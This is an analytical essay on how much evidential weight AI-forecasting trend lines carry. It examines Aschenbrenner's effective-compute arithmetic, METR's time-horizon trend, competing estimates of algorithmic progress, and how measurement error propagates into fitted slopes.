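# Whether trend lines fitted to rough estimates count as evidence in AI forecasting

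## What a trend-line forecast claims, and when a fitted line is evidence

A trend-line forecast takes a quantity that researchers have measured or estimated at several past dates, plots it against time, and extends the line through the points into the future. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on this method. They plot the computation used to train a system, its scores on standard tests, or the length of the tasks it can finish, and read off the year in which the line reaches a level they associate with some large event, most often the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). That term has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some of the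 points on these charts are measurements. Others are guesses to the nearest factor of ten, partly because AI companies keep many of the underlying figures secret. Critics and defenders of the method disagree about whether a line through such points is evidence about the future or only illustrates the forecaster's opinion.

The argument centers on three forecasts. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He reached that date in the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, by adding up past and expected growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. In March 2025, METR, a research non-profit, published a plot of the length of software task that successive AI systems complete half the time, and found that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Also in 2025,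 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that runs from that year's systems to AI that automates AI research. They based its dates on a quantitative timeline model.

### Logarithmic scales, orders of magnitude and doubling times

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal differences, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year (exponential growth) appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart and as a steepening curve on an ordinary one. If y = A × 10^(bt), with t in years, then log₁₀ y = log₁₀ A + bt, which is a straight line with slope b.

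The slope is in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner counts a threefold increase as 0.5 OOMs, a thirtyfold increase as 1.5 and a hundredfold increase as 2. The unit is convenient because OOMs add where factors multiply. A hundredfold gain in hardware and a thirtyfold gain in algorithms make 3.5 OOMs together, a factor of about 3,000. A doubling is 0.30 OOMs, so a quantity that grows by b OOMs a year doubles every 0.30/b years. At 0.5 OOMs a year, Aschenbrenner's figure for the computation used in training, the doubling time is 0.6 years, or about seven months. METR's line for task length has almost the same slope, although it measures minutes and hours of human work rather than arithmetic operations.

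The logarithmic scale makes errors look small. On an axis that covers ten OOMs, an estimate wrong by a factor of three is misplaced by only a twentieth of the chart's height. The scale can also mislead readers because equal distances on the chart may not be equal steps in anything important. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for the AIs. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and elsewhere it rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a system than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both moves cover the same distance on the chart.

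### Fitted lines and drawn lines

Real data points rarely fall exactly on a line, so fitting one requires a rule. The usual rule is least squares, which picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between it and the points. Suppose a quantity stands at 1, 5, 8 and 40 in four successive years. The base-ten logarithms are about 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6. Least squares gives the line 0.05 + 0.5t, where t is the number of years since the first, and this line misses the four points by 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05. The estimated growth rate is the slope, 0.5 OOMs a year.

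METR's published trend is fitted the same way. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives it as log h = β₀ + β₁d, where h is a system's time horizon and d its release date, and cites METR's R² of 0.98. R² is the share of the points' vertical spread that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 when every point lies on the line. A high R² can look more impressive than it is. The four invented points above have an R² of 0.96, and so would a long series whose points typically missed the line by a factor of two, if their logarithms had a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.5 OOMs. R² also describes only the dates used in the fit.

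A fitted line is placed by applying a stated rule to data, so anyone with the same data can reproduce it. For example, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to the end of 2030 by fitting ordinary least squares to logged values for 10 of the 32 models in METR's data set, those with "gpt" in their names. The rule leaves choices open, such as which models to include, but a reader can see the choice and try another. A drawn line is placed by its author's judgement. The line in Aschenbrenner's chart of effective compute is an example. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by an estimate of how much more each unit achieves because of better algorithms, and the chart's caption includes the phrase "rough estimates of past and future scaleup".

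The distinction is about the line, and the quality of the points is a separate question. Least squares fits a line to guesses just as it does to measurements, and the chart looks the same.

### Three claims in one forecast

Aschenbrenner's forecast requires more than he suggested when he wrote that it "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". It first makes a claim about the past, that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), two of OpenAI's language models. It then claims that the trend will continue, adding a further 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5, by the end of 2027. It also needs a linking assumption, which connects the plotted quantity to the outcome that people care about. Aschenbrenner assumes that growth on this scale, together with "unhobbling" (his word for gains from tools, prompting and further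 training that let a model use abilities it already has), will take AI from the level of a smart high-school student to that of an expert who can do an AI researcher's job.

Each of these claims needs its own support. Evidence for the claim about the past comes from hardware, training runs and published results. As evidence that the trend will continue, Aschenbrenner points to investment in very large computing clusters, though he says that running out of internet text could stall progress. The linking assumption depends on a judgement about how much earlier OOMs improved AI systems and whether the next ones will improve them as much, since nobody had seen the effect of five more OOMs when he wrote. The same compute figures can therefore strongly support the claim about the past but barely support the linking assumption.

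Sarma and colleagues find the same two gaps in trend extrapolation generally. They write that it "assumes continuity" and that the relationship between the things it can measure and general intelligence "is unclear". Their own account of METR's trend has both gaps. Writing in early 2026, they reasoned from a doubling time to agents that could carry out weeklong projects, and from those agents to "potentially unlocking the automated R&D feedback loop". They acknowledge the assumption behind the second step only with the word "potentially".

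### Evidence as a ratio

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another, so asking whether a line is evidence requires at least two hypotheses. Data favour hypothesis A over hypothesis B if they are more probable on A than on B, and the likelihood ratio, P(data | A) divided by P(data | B), measures by how much. James Hawthorne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, derives this from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of new information. The odds on A against B after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and the data affect the odds only through this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1 and odds of 1 to 100 into 1 to 10, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

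The classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects this account of evidence. Likelihoodists accept it, but only for hypotheses exact enough to give every possible observation a definite probability, and "growth will go on" is not that exact. To use the ratio at all, a forecaster has to say how fast the growth is and how far a recorded figure may stray from the true one, which is useful in itself.

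So take two exact hypotheses about some quantity over some period. On the fast hypothesis it grew by 2 OOMs and on the slow one by 1. The recorded estimate is 2. Suppose that estimates scatter around the true value in a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s, in OOMs. The height of that curve at a distance x from its centre is proportional to exp(−x²/(2s²)). The estimate lies at distance 0 from the fast hypothesis and distance 1 from the slow one, so the likelihood ratio in favour of fast growth is

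exp(0) / exp(−1/(2s²)) = exp(1/(2s²)).

The table shows this calculation for three sizes of error. The fourth column assumes the reader began at even odds. The last column gives the chance that the estimate would fall below 1.5, and so favour the slow hypothesis, if growth was fast.

| Error s (OOMs) | The same error as a factor | Likelihood ratio for fast growth | Probability of fast growth, from even odds | Chance of a misleading estimate |
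|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | about 268,000 | over 99.999% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 88% | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.65 | 62% | 31% |

An estimate with an error of a full OOM, meaning it is good to a factor of ten, is still weak evidence, enough to move someone from 50% to 62% on fast growth. With an error of half an OOM, the evidence is respectable, though a reader who started at odds of 1 to 10 for fast growth would end at 0.74 to 1 and still think slow growth more likely. No estimate is too rough to count at all, but the evidence weakens steeply as the error grows, because the exponent in the likelihood ratio depends on the square of the error. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 OOM cuts the ratio by a factor of about 36,000.

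Several rough estimates can make up for this if their errors are independent, because their ratios then multiply. Four estimates of 2, each with an error of 1 OOM, would give a combined ratio of 7.4, the same as a single estimate of 2 with an error of half an OOM. If all four rest on the same guessed input, they provide little more evidence than one.

### When better data do not help

A likelihood ratio can also be weak for a reason that more precise measurement can't fix. Suppose one hypothesis is that growth will continue for years, and the other is that it has continued until now but will stop next year. Both give every past point the same probability, so the ratio is 1 whether the measurement error is a full OOM or a hundredth of one, even if the points fall exactly on a line.

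Real rival curves seldom match so exactly, but they can come close. An S-curve (growth that starts out exponential, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling) departs from the exponential gradually, and at the midpoint it is only a factor of two, or 0.3 OOMs, below it. With an error of half an OOM, a data point lying exactly on the S-curve at its midpoint would favour the S-curve by a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading systems, the newest from November 2025, and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, whereas METR's own S-curve fit had put it far in the future. They concluded that it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone", and they allow that continued exponential growth is plausible. Their conclusion applies to the data they had, and new points can separate curves that old ones could not. METR kept adding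 points until May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian, who worked from the longer series, still describe the observed growth as exponential and do not challenge it.

A long record is strong evidence against the idea that a trend is fragile, provided that nobody picked the series because it had lasted. Aschenbrenner cites a decade and a half of steady growth in training computation. If such growth had a 50% chance of stopping in any given year, the probability of fifteen unbroken years would be about 1 in 33,000; if the yearly chance were 10%, it would be 21%. The record is much weaker evidence on whether the yearly chance is 10% or 5%, because fifteen unbroken years are only 2.25 times as likely at 5% as at 10%. Over a four-year forecast, the trend would have a 66% chance of lasting at the 10% rate and an 81% chance at the 5% rate. Stronger evidence for one rate over the other has to come from outside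 the line, such as from chip orders, budgets, the supply of training data, or the history of comparable trends, which affects the odds one starts with. Sarma and colleagues count it in the method's favour that similar extrapolations have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, and they give Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as their example.

The record of compute growth alone is not evidence for or against the linking assumption. Its likelihood ratio is 1, because the past figures for training computation are equally probable whether five more orders of magnitude would give an expert-level system or a better chatbot. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a record of which abilities appeared at which level of compute. Aschenbrenner's record consists of three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, which he grades as a preschooler, an elementary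 schooler and a smart high-schooler. He supports the grades with examples and test scores, and he calls the comparison "highly imperfect".

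## Tracing the line back to its inputs: "counting the OOMs"

Aschenbrenner introduces school grades in the last step of his argument, where he converts effective compute into ability. The earlier steps are arithmetic that a reader can redo, using about a dozen figures. The figures are in the main text of *Situational Awareness*, but much of the reasoning behind the weaker ones is in the footnotes.

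### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

To measure past progress, Aschenbrenner adds two quantities. The first is raw training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. His figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models: about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. He rounds the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to about 2 OOMs and the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to 1.5 to 2 OOMs. The total is 3.5 to 4 OOMs, and he writes that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. Dividing the figures directly gives 2,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.3 to 4 OOMs. Rounding therefore raises the bottom of the range by 0.2 OOMs, which is small compared with the fivefold uncertainty in the GPT-4 estimate.

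The other quantity is algorithmic efficiency, the compute saved when a better method reaches the same performance. Aschenbrenner estimates the gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4 at 1 to 2 OOMs. His evidence in the main text includes falling prices, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data (the "Chinchilla" result, which he estimates gave a gain of 3x or more), and a set of small design changes that together gave about 6x at small scale.

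According to a footnote, the range comes from the long-run trend of 0.5 OOMs a year, not from adding these up. Four years between the two releases would give 2 OOMs. But GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI has said that it finished GPT-4's main training run in 2022, so perhaps only two years of progress should count, which gives 1. The 1 to 2 OOMs of past algorithmic gains are therefore the trend rate multiplied by two guesses at the elapsed time, so they are not an independent check on that rate. He multiplies the same rate by four more years to project future gains.

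Adding the two low ends and the two high ends gives his total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

### From GPT-4 to the end of 2027

For the years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner thinks a further 2 OOMs of compute are "very likely", which would require a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He calls an increase closer to 3 OOMs "plausible", with a cluster costing over $100 billion. He expects another 1 to 3 OOMs from algorithms, with a best guess of 2. Adding the low ends and the high ends of these ranges gives his total of 3 to 6 OOMs. His best guess for the total, about 5, is harder to reproduce. If algorithms contribute 2 OOMs, compute has to contribute the full 3, which he calls only plausible. The middle of his compute range would give a total of 4.5.

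The "~100,000x" in the chapter's opening is the same 5 OOMs, and it doesn't follow from the rates he gives. At 0.5 OOMs a year for compute and 0.5 for algorithms, effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. Over four years that is 4 OOMs, or 10,000x, while 100,000x would require 1.25 OOMs a year.

Counting from the actual dates closes most of the gap. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 4.8 years before the end of 2027, which at his rates gives 4.8 OOMs, or about 60,000x. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training run in 2022 gives slightly more than five years. So 100,000x is defensible as a round number for the end of 2027, but it is ten times too high for "four years", the phrase he uses. The same factor of ten affects his illustration that a leading lab will be able to train a GPT-4-level model in a minute. If GPT-4 took three months, or about 130,000 minutes, 5 OOMs would cut that to 1.3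 minutes, 4 OOMs to 13 minutes, and his low end of 3 OOMs to more than two hours.

His claim that the next four years will bring "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized" jump has a larger problem. The first jump was 4.5 to 6 OOMs in four years, more than 1 OOM a year, because compute rose by about 2 OOMs in the year between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Aschenbrenner calls that year "an unusual overhang", when OpenAI went from a small experiment to a whole data centre, which it could do only once. Four years at the trend rates give 4 OOMs, less than the smallest estimate of the first jump. Only the upper half of his forecast, from 4.5 to 6 OOMs, matches the first jump. His comparison with children's schooling only works if the two jumps are about the same size, so it fails in the lower half of his range.

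Aschenbrenner does warn that "the error bars are large". His main worry is that labs will run short of text to train on. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, contains only about 30 trillion without duplicates. Training on the same text repeatedly helps, but the benefit falls to almost nothing after about 16 passes. He expects the labs to get around the shortage because insiders are optimistic, people learn from textbooks by working through problems, and AlphaGo, the Go program, improved by playing against itself. He adds that success could make models much better than the trend implies, so the trend could be too low as well as too high.

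The projection of 3 to 6 OOMs includes none of this. A shortage of text would mostly reduce how much each OOM improves the models, so the line could continue as projected to 2027 even if the models stopped improving. He also doesn't expect the line to stay straight for long. In an addendum he forecasts more than 10 OOMs over the decade and then a "slow slog", because spending can't keep multiplying once a cluster costs a noticeable share of GDP.

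### Where each number comes from

The chapter's figures are of four kinds.

| Kind of input | Examples | Part in the effective-compute line |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Exam and benchmark scores; the prices companies charge for using their models | None directly. The scores support the school grades, and the prices support the figure for algorithms |
| Estimated by others | Training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4; growth of about 0.5 OOMs a year in compute and in algorithmic efficiency | 3.5 to 4 of the 4.5 to 6 OOMs up to GPT-4, and the rates behind the rest |
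| Inferred by Aschenbrenner | 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic gains up to GPT-4; 2 to 3 OOMs of compute and 1 to 3 of algorithms by the end of 2027 | The other 1 to 2 OOMs up to GPT-4, and all 3 to 6 afterwards |
| Assigned by analogy | Preschooler, elementary schooler, smart high-schooler; "drop-in remote worker" | None. They are labels beside the line |

Aschenbrenner measured no part of the line directly. Up to GPT-4, between two thirds and four fifths of the rise comes from Epoch AI's compute estimates, and the rest is his inference from a trend in algorithms. After GPT-4 the whole line is inference, although for compute he could point to investment already under way. This is a reasonable way to build a forecast. But readers are likely to find the chapter's measured quantities, the exam results and prices, most convincing, and these don't determine the line's position at any point.

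Aschenbrenner uses prices to estimate how much algorithms contributed to the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At release, each model cost roughly $60 per million tokens of output. He takes price as a guide to the cost of running a model, and that cost as a guide to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters should grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute. If the running cost stayed level, better algorithms must have offset that growth, so they account for about half of the rise in effective compute. Raw compute rose by 1.5 to 2 OOMs over the same period, so algorithms would have contributed the same amount, which is the upper part of his range. He rightly calls the calculation "very naive", because price also reflects profit margins, chip costs and competition.

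Later work suggests how much those matter. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5 to 10 times a year for frontier models. When they looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, about 3x a year remained for algorithms. Treating the whole price fall as algorithmic progress would overstate that progress by 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs a year, or 0.9 to 2.1 OOMs over four years.

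The chapter's most dramatic figure about algorithms is also inferred from prices. It charts the cost of solving about half the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, which Aschenbrenner says fell by nearly 3 OOMs, "1,000x", in less than two years. His footnote calculates the fall in two steps. The first compares GPT-4 with Minerva, an earlier Google model that answered each question 64 times and took the majority answer. He assumes that the answer makes up a third of the cost of a single attempt and that the question is paid for only once, so 64 attempts cost about 20 times as much as one. He leaves out a further factor of 2 to 3 for Minerva's running cost, which came from "a knowledgeable friend". The second step compares GPT-4 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was 57 to 85 times cheaper per token. He reduces this to 30 in case Flash used more tokens. Multiplying 20 by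 30 gives 600, or 2.8 OOMs.

His adjustments are cautious, and 600 is close enough to 1,000 at this level of precision. But the figure is for the cost of running models, and his line adds up savings in training. He concedes that the figure "may or may not correspond" to those savings.

### Is the OOM a made-up unit?

Some critics of the essay object to its unit. They say an order of magnitude is a clear idea, but Aschenbrenner leaves it unclear what he is measuring in orders of magnitude. Sometimes he counts computation, sometimes improvements in algorithms (including unhobbling), and sometimes the abilities of the finished models. No one can measure a total that mixes these, so the critics call it a made-up unit that exists only within his story.

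Defenders reply that he says what he is counting. Researchers can count the computation in a training run. They can define an algorithmic gain by the fraction of the old computation that now reaches the same performance, and an unhobbling gain by the extra training computation that would have brought the same improvement. Defenders admit that unhobbling gains are vague and hard to measure, but they don't think that makes them unreal. Critics answer that "OOM" in the chapter usually refers to the combined total, and that being able to measure one part does not make the total measurable. They accept that unhobbling improves models but doubt that it does so exponentially.

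The critics are partly wrong about the chart. According to its caption, the line covers only physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, not unhobbling, and ability appears only in the school grades beside the line. The line does have a unit, which is the amount of computation a fixed, older method would have needed to match the model.

The defenders' definition works only for a stated measure of performance and a stated scale of training. Adding OOMs of efficiency to OOMs of compute is valid only if the efficiency gain is the same for large and small training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, describes an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues in which the gain grew with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. To match the LSTM's performance, the Transformer needed 6.3 times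 less computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸. A model's effective compute therefore depends on which older method is the reference and how far its results are extrapolated. GPT-4's training run was larger than 10²³ FLOP, and no one has tested 2019 methods at that scale.

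The objection is strongest against unhobbling. Aschenbrenner says that training on human feedback made a small model as popular with human raters as one more than 100 times larger, and that getting a model to reason step by step was worth more than 10x on maths problems. But the first factor applies to raters' preferences and the second to maths, so multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning. His most ambitious equivalent comes from the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs more computation during play made up for about 1 OOM less in training. If language models behaved the same way, he writes, 4 OOMs more thinking time might be worth 3 OOMs of training. The chapter also has little trend to extend. The closest thing is three METR scores for GPT-4, which rose from 5% for the raw model to 20% at release and nearly 40% with better training and tools. Aschenbrenner says the gains from unhobbling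 are hard to place on a common scale and rightly keeps them off the chart, but his conclusion still depends on them.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers still use effective compute, often with Aschenbrenner's growth rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites him for the idea and "conservatively" puts growth at about 10x a year, the same 1 OOM. Later estimates of growth in physical compute are close to each other and slightly above his 0.5 OOMs a year. *From AGI to ASI* gives about 4x a year (0.6 OOMs) for the largest training runs over the past decade, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5x (0.7 OOMs). The evidence for his rate of algorithmic progress is much weaker.

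Aschenbrenner drew on two Epoch AI estimates. He gives the first, for image recognition, as roughly 0.5 OOMs a year, but Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* puts it at 0.4, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. The second covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is 2.7x or 0.43 OOMs a year. Rounding 0.43 to 0.5 adds about 0.3 OOMs over four years. Over the same period, the ends of the image-recognition interval give 1.0 and 3.1 OOMs, almost exactly his forecast range of 1 to 3, so he represented the uncertainty in that estimate fairly.

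Researchers do not observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in models is explained by extra compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth from the output that labour and capital do not explain. Any mistake about the effect of compute therefore ends up in the estimate for algorithms.

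Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how sensitive the result can be. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks. Then they assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F according to

C = k log F + b,

where k is the gain in capability from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To find k, they needed models trained by the same recipe at different sizes, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

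Since k is in the exponent, small differences in it have large effects. Llama 2 gave a k of 0.20 and Llama 3.1 gave 0.12. With Δb held at 0.297, those values alone would mean 4.4x and 12x a year. The full calculation, which also re-estimates b for each k, gives 4x and 20x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so they report a range from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x.

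Other methods gave different estimates from the same data. Estimating k from all the models at once gave 2.7x or 3.5x a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the method attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20x, though the same overlap makes it hard to separate the two effects. Direct comparisons of later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. With this last method, a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, which implies a gain of 5¹², or 244 million times, a year.

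The highest estimate also appeared in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The slopes ranged from about 2x to about 30,000x a year. Their median was 16x, and their average, using weights he chose himself, was 57x, rounded to 60× in the title. His overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

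Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Shah withdrew that claim, though he still thought the wide spread of slopes showed that the method was unreliable. He agreed that 3x was too low for what Scher was measuring. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match one September 2025 model would fall 20x within a year, and Shah predicted about 13x.

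Scher measured catch-up, the fall in the cost of reaching a level of performance after someone has already reached it. Unlike the leader, followers know the result is possible and can train on text that the leading model produced. Scher separates catch-up from frontier progress, which is how much better the leading models become for a given amount of compute. Aschenbrenner's line needs the rate of frontier progress. The catch-up rate suits other questions, such as how soon a small computing cluster could train a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) addresses that concern and gives the range of published estimates as 3x to 60x a year, but the 60x figure should not be used in Aschenbrenner's line.

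The time period and the stage of training also explain some of the disagreement. The older Epoch estimate stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's period includes the spread of reasoning models, which are trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. These models appear to need little training computation for the scores they get, partly because they use more computation each time they answer.

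Estimates made in 2026 have not settled the matter. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho guessed that training efficiency improves 10x a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He joked that the guess might depend on what he had for breakfast. He doubted that new algorithms could explain such a high rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at 10x a year DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs don't look that different. He thinks better training data explains much of the gap, and that some of the rest comes from a few older inventions, such as the Transformer, that give larger gains as training runs grow.

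Experiments that hold those other factors fixed still give much lower figures. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of about 1.6x a year at fixed data and model size. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a gain of only 7.5x to algorithmic improvements shared across the industry, while compute grew nearly 5,000x. It also finds that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need for the same capability. That is a problem for estimates, including the older Epoch one, that assume every lab has equally good methods at a given date.

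The table puts the main estimates in Aschenbrenner's units.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | OOMs over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's trend (2024) | Training base models | about 3x | 2 (his range is 1 to 3) |
| Older Epoch estimate (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6x (1x to 50x) | 3.1 (0 to 6.8) |
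| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16x to 57x | 4.8 to 7.0 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including better data | 10x (2x to 50x) | 4 (1.2 to 6.8) |
| Gundlach | Algorithms alone, at fixed data and size | 1.6x | 0.8 |

Gundlach's figure is too narrow for Aschenbrenner's purpose, because Aschenbrenner counts improvements in training data as algorithmic gains. The 6x estimate from Ho and colleagues fits his definition better and would raise his best guess for algorithms from 2 OOMs to about 3. But its range runs from 0 to 6.8 OOMs, which is wider than the range he forecasts for compute and algorithms together. Ho's 10x estimate would add 4 OOMs, but it includes the later stages of training, which Aschenbrenner counts as unhobbling. Using 10x in the line and then adding unhobbling would count the gains from reasoning training twice.

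## Working out how much error rough inputs carry into the line

Ho and colleagues' range for algorithmic progress, from no gain to 50x a year, is too wide to use in a forecast without working out how it affects the result. An error can add scatter around a trend line, move the line up or down, or change its slope, depending on where it enters the calculation. Errors in the slope matter most because their effect grows with every year of extrapolation. METR's time horizons are the best documented case, since METR publishes its results and several people have recalculated them.

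### Adding uncertain orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's forecast for the end of 2027 is a sum of 2 to 3 OOMs from compute and 1 to 3 from algorithms. He attached no probabilities to these ranges, but suppose they mean 2.5 ± 0.5 and 2 ± 1, where each ± is a standard deviation. The total is 4.5, and its standard deviation s follows from

s² = 0.5² + 1² + 2ρ × 0.5 × 1,

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the total is 4.5 ± 1.1. If they always move together, ρ is 1 and the total is 4.5 ± 1.5. Aschenbrenner added the low ends and then the high ends, which amounts to assuming the second case. In ordinary numbers, 4.5 ± 1.1 OOMs runs from about 2,400x to 420,000x, and 4.5 ± 1.5 runs from 1,000x to 1,000,000x.

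Most of the combined error comes from the uncertainty about algorithms. If the two errors are independent, halving that uncertainty would reduce the combined error from ± 1.1 to ± 0.7, while halving the uncertainty about compute would only reduce it to ± 1.0. Better figures for GPU purchases would therefore improve this forecast only a little.

Errors in projections of future compute and algorithmic progress are probably correlated to some extent, because the same money pays for computing clusters and for the experiments that produce better algorithms, so a fall in investment would slow both. In estimates of past progress, the errors can cancel. Ho and colleagues use the formula C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and k is the slope. The contribution of algorithms is b/k, so effective compute is log F + b/k, which equals C/k. If someone overstates F threefold, the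 formula understates the algorithmic part by the same factor and the total stays the same, so only errors in C and k remain. Errors don't cancel this way in Aschenbrenner's line, because he added compute estimates to a rate of algorithmic progress that he took from elsewhere.

Dividing an error in OOMs by the growth rate turns it into an error in time. At 1 OOM a year, an error of ±1.1 OOMs means an error of ±1.1 years in the date when the line reaches a given level.

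### Errors on the two axes

Now take a series of estimates plotted by date, each wrong by a random amount. An estimate that is too high is as likely to come early in the series as late, so on average these vertical errors make the line neither steeper nor flatter. They do make the slope less certain. For a least-squares line, the standard error of the slope, meaning its typical distance from the true value, is

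s / √Σ(t − t̄)²,

where s is now the error of each estimate, t its date and t̄ the average date. With five yearly estimates, each good to half an OOM, the sum under the root is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, and the standard error is 0.16 OOMs a year. If the fitted slope is 0.5 OOMs a year, the true one could easily be 0.34 or 0.66, which means a doubling time anywhere from five and a half to eleven months. With ten yearly estimates the sum is 82.5 and the standard error falls to 0.055.

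This is the most favourable case for rough data. Guesses that are each off by a factor of three can be used to estimate a growth rate to within about 10%, if there are enough of them, they span a long enough period, and their errors are independent. Forecasts from the line are less certain than the slope suggests. With the five estimates, the line's own error is about 0.4 orders of magnitude at the last data point and 1 order of magnitude four years later, assuming growth really is exponential.

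If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the line moves up but its slope doesn't change. If they are all twice the true value, every predicted date comes one doubling time earlier.

Horizontal errors flatten the line. They spread the points out sideways without changing their height, so the same rise covers a longer distance. If the errors are independent of the true values, the fitted slope is on average the true slope multiplied by

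var(x) / (var(x) + var(error)),

where var(x) is the variance of the true horizontal values. This hardly affects charts against time, because release dates are known to the day. It does affect charts whose horizontal axis is itself an estimate, such as training compute. Suppose the true compute of a set of models has a standard deviation of 1 OOM and the estimates of it are off by 0.5. The multiplier is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so the slope comes out 20% too low. For Ho and colleagues that slope is k. A true k of 0.168 would appear as 0.134, and the same data would then imply that algorithms improve 9x a year instead of 6x.

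### Errors that grow with time

Vertical errors are damaging when they grow in one direction toward the end of the series. Suppose a quantity doubles every 6 months and researchers follow it for 24 months, so that it doubles four times, a 16-fold rise. If the newest point is twice as high as it should be, the rise looks 32-fold, which is five doublings, or one every 4.8 months. A least-squares fit to five points six months apart reduces the error slightly, because it also uses the points in between, and gives a doubling time of 5.0 months.

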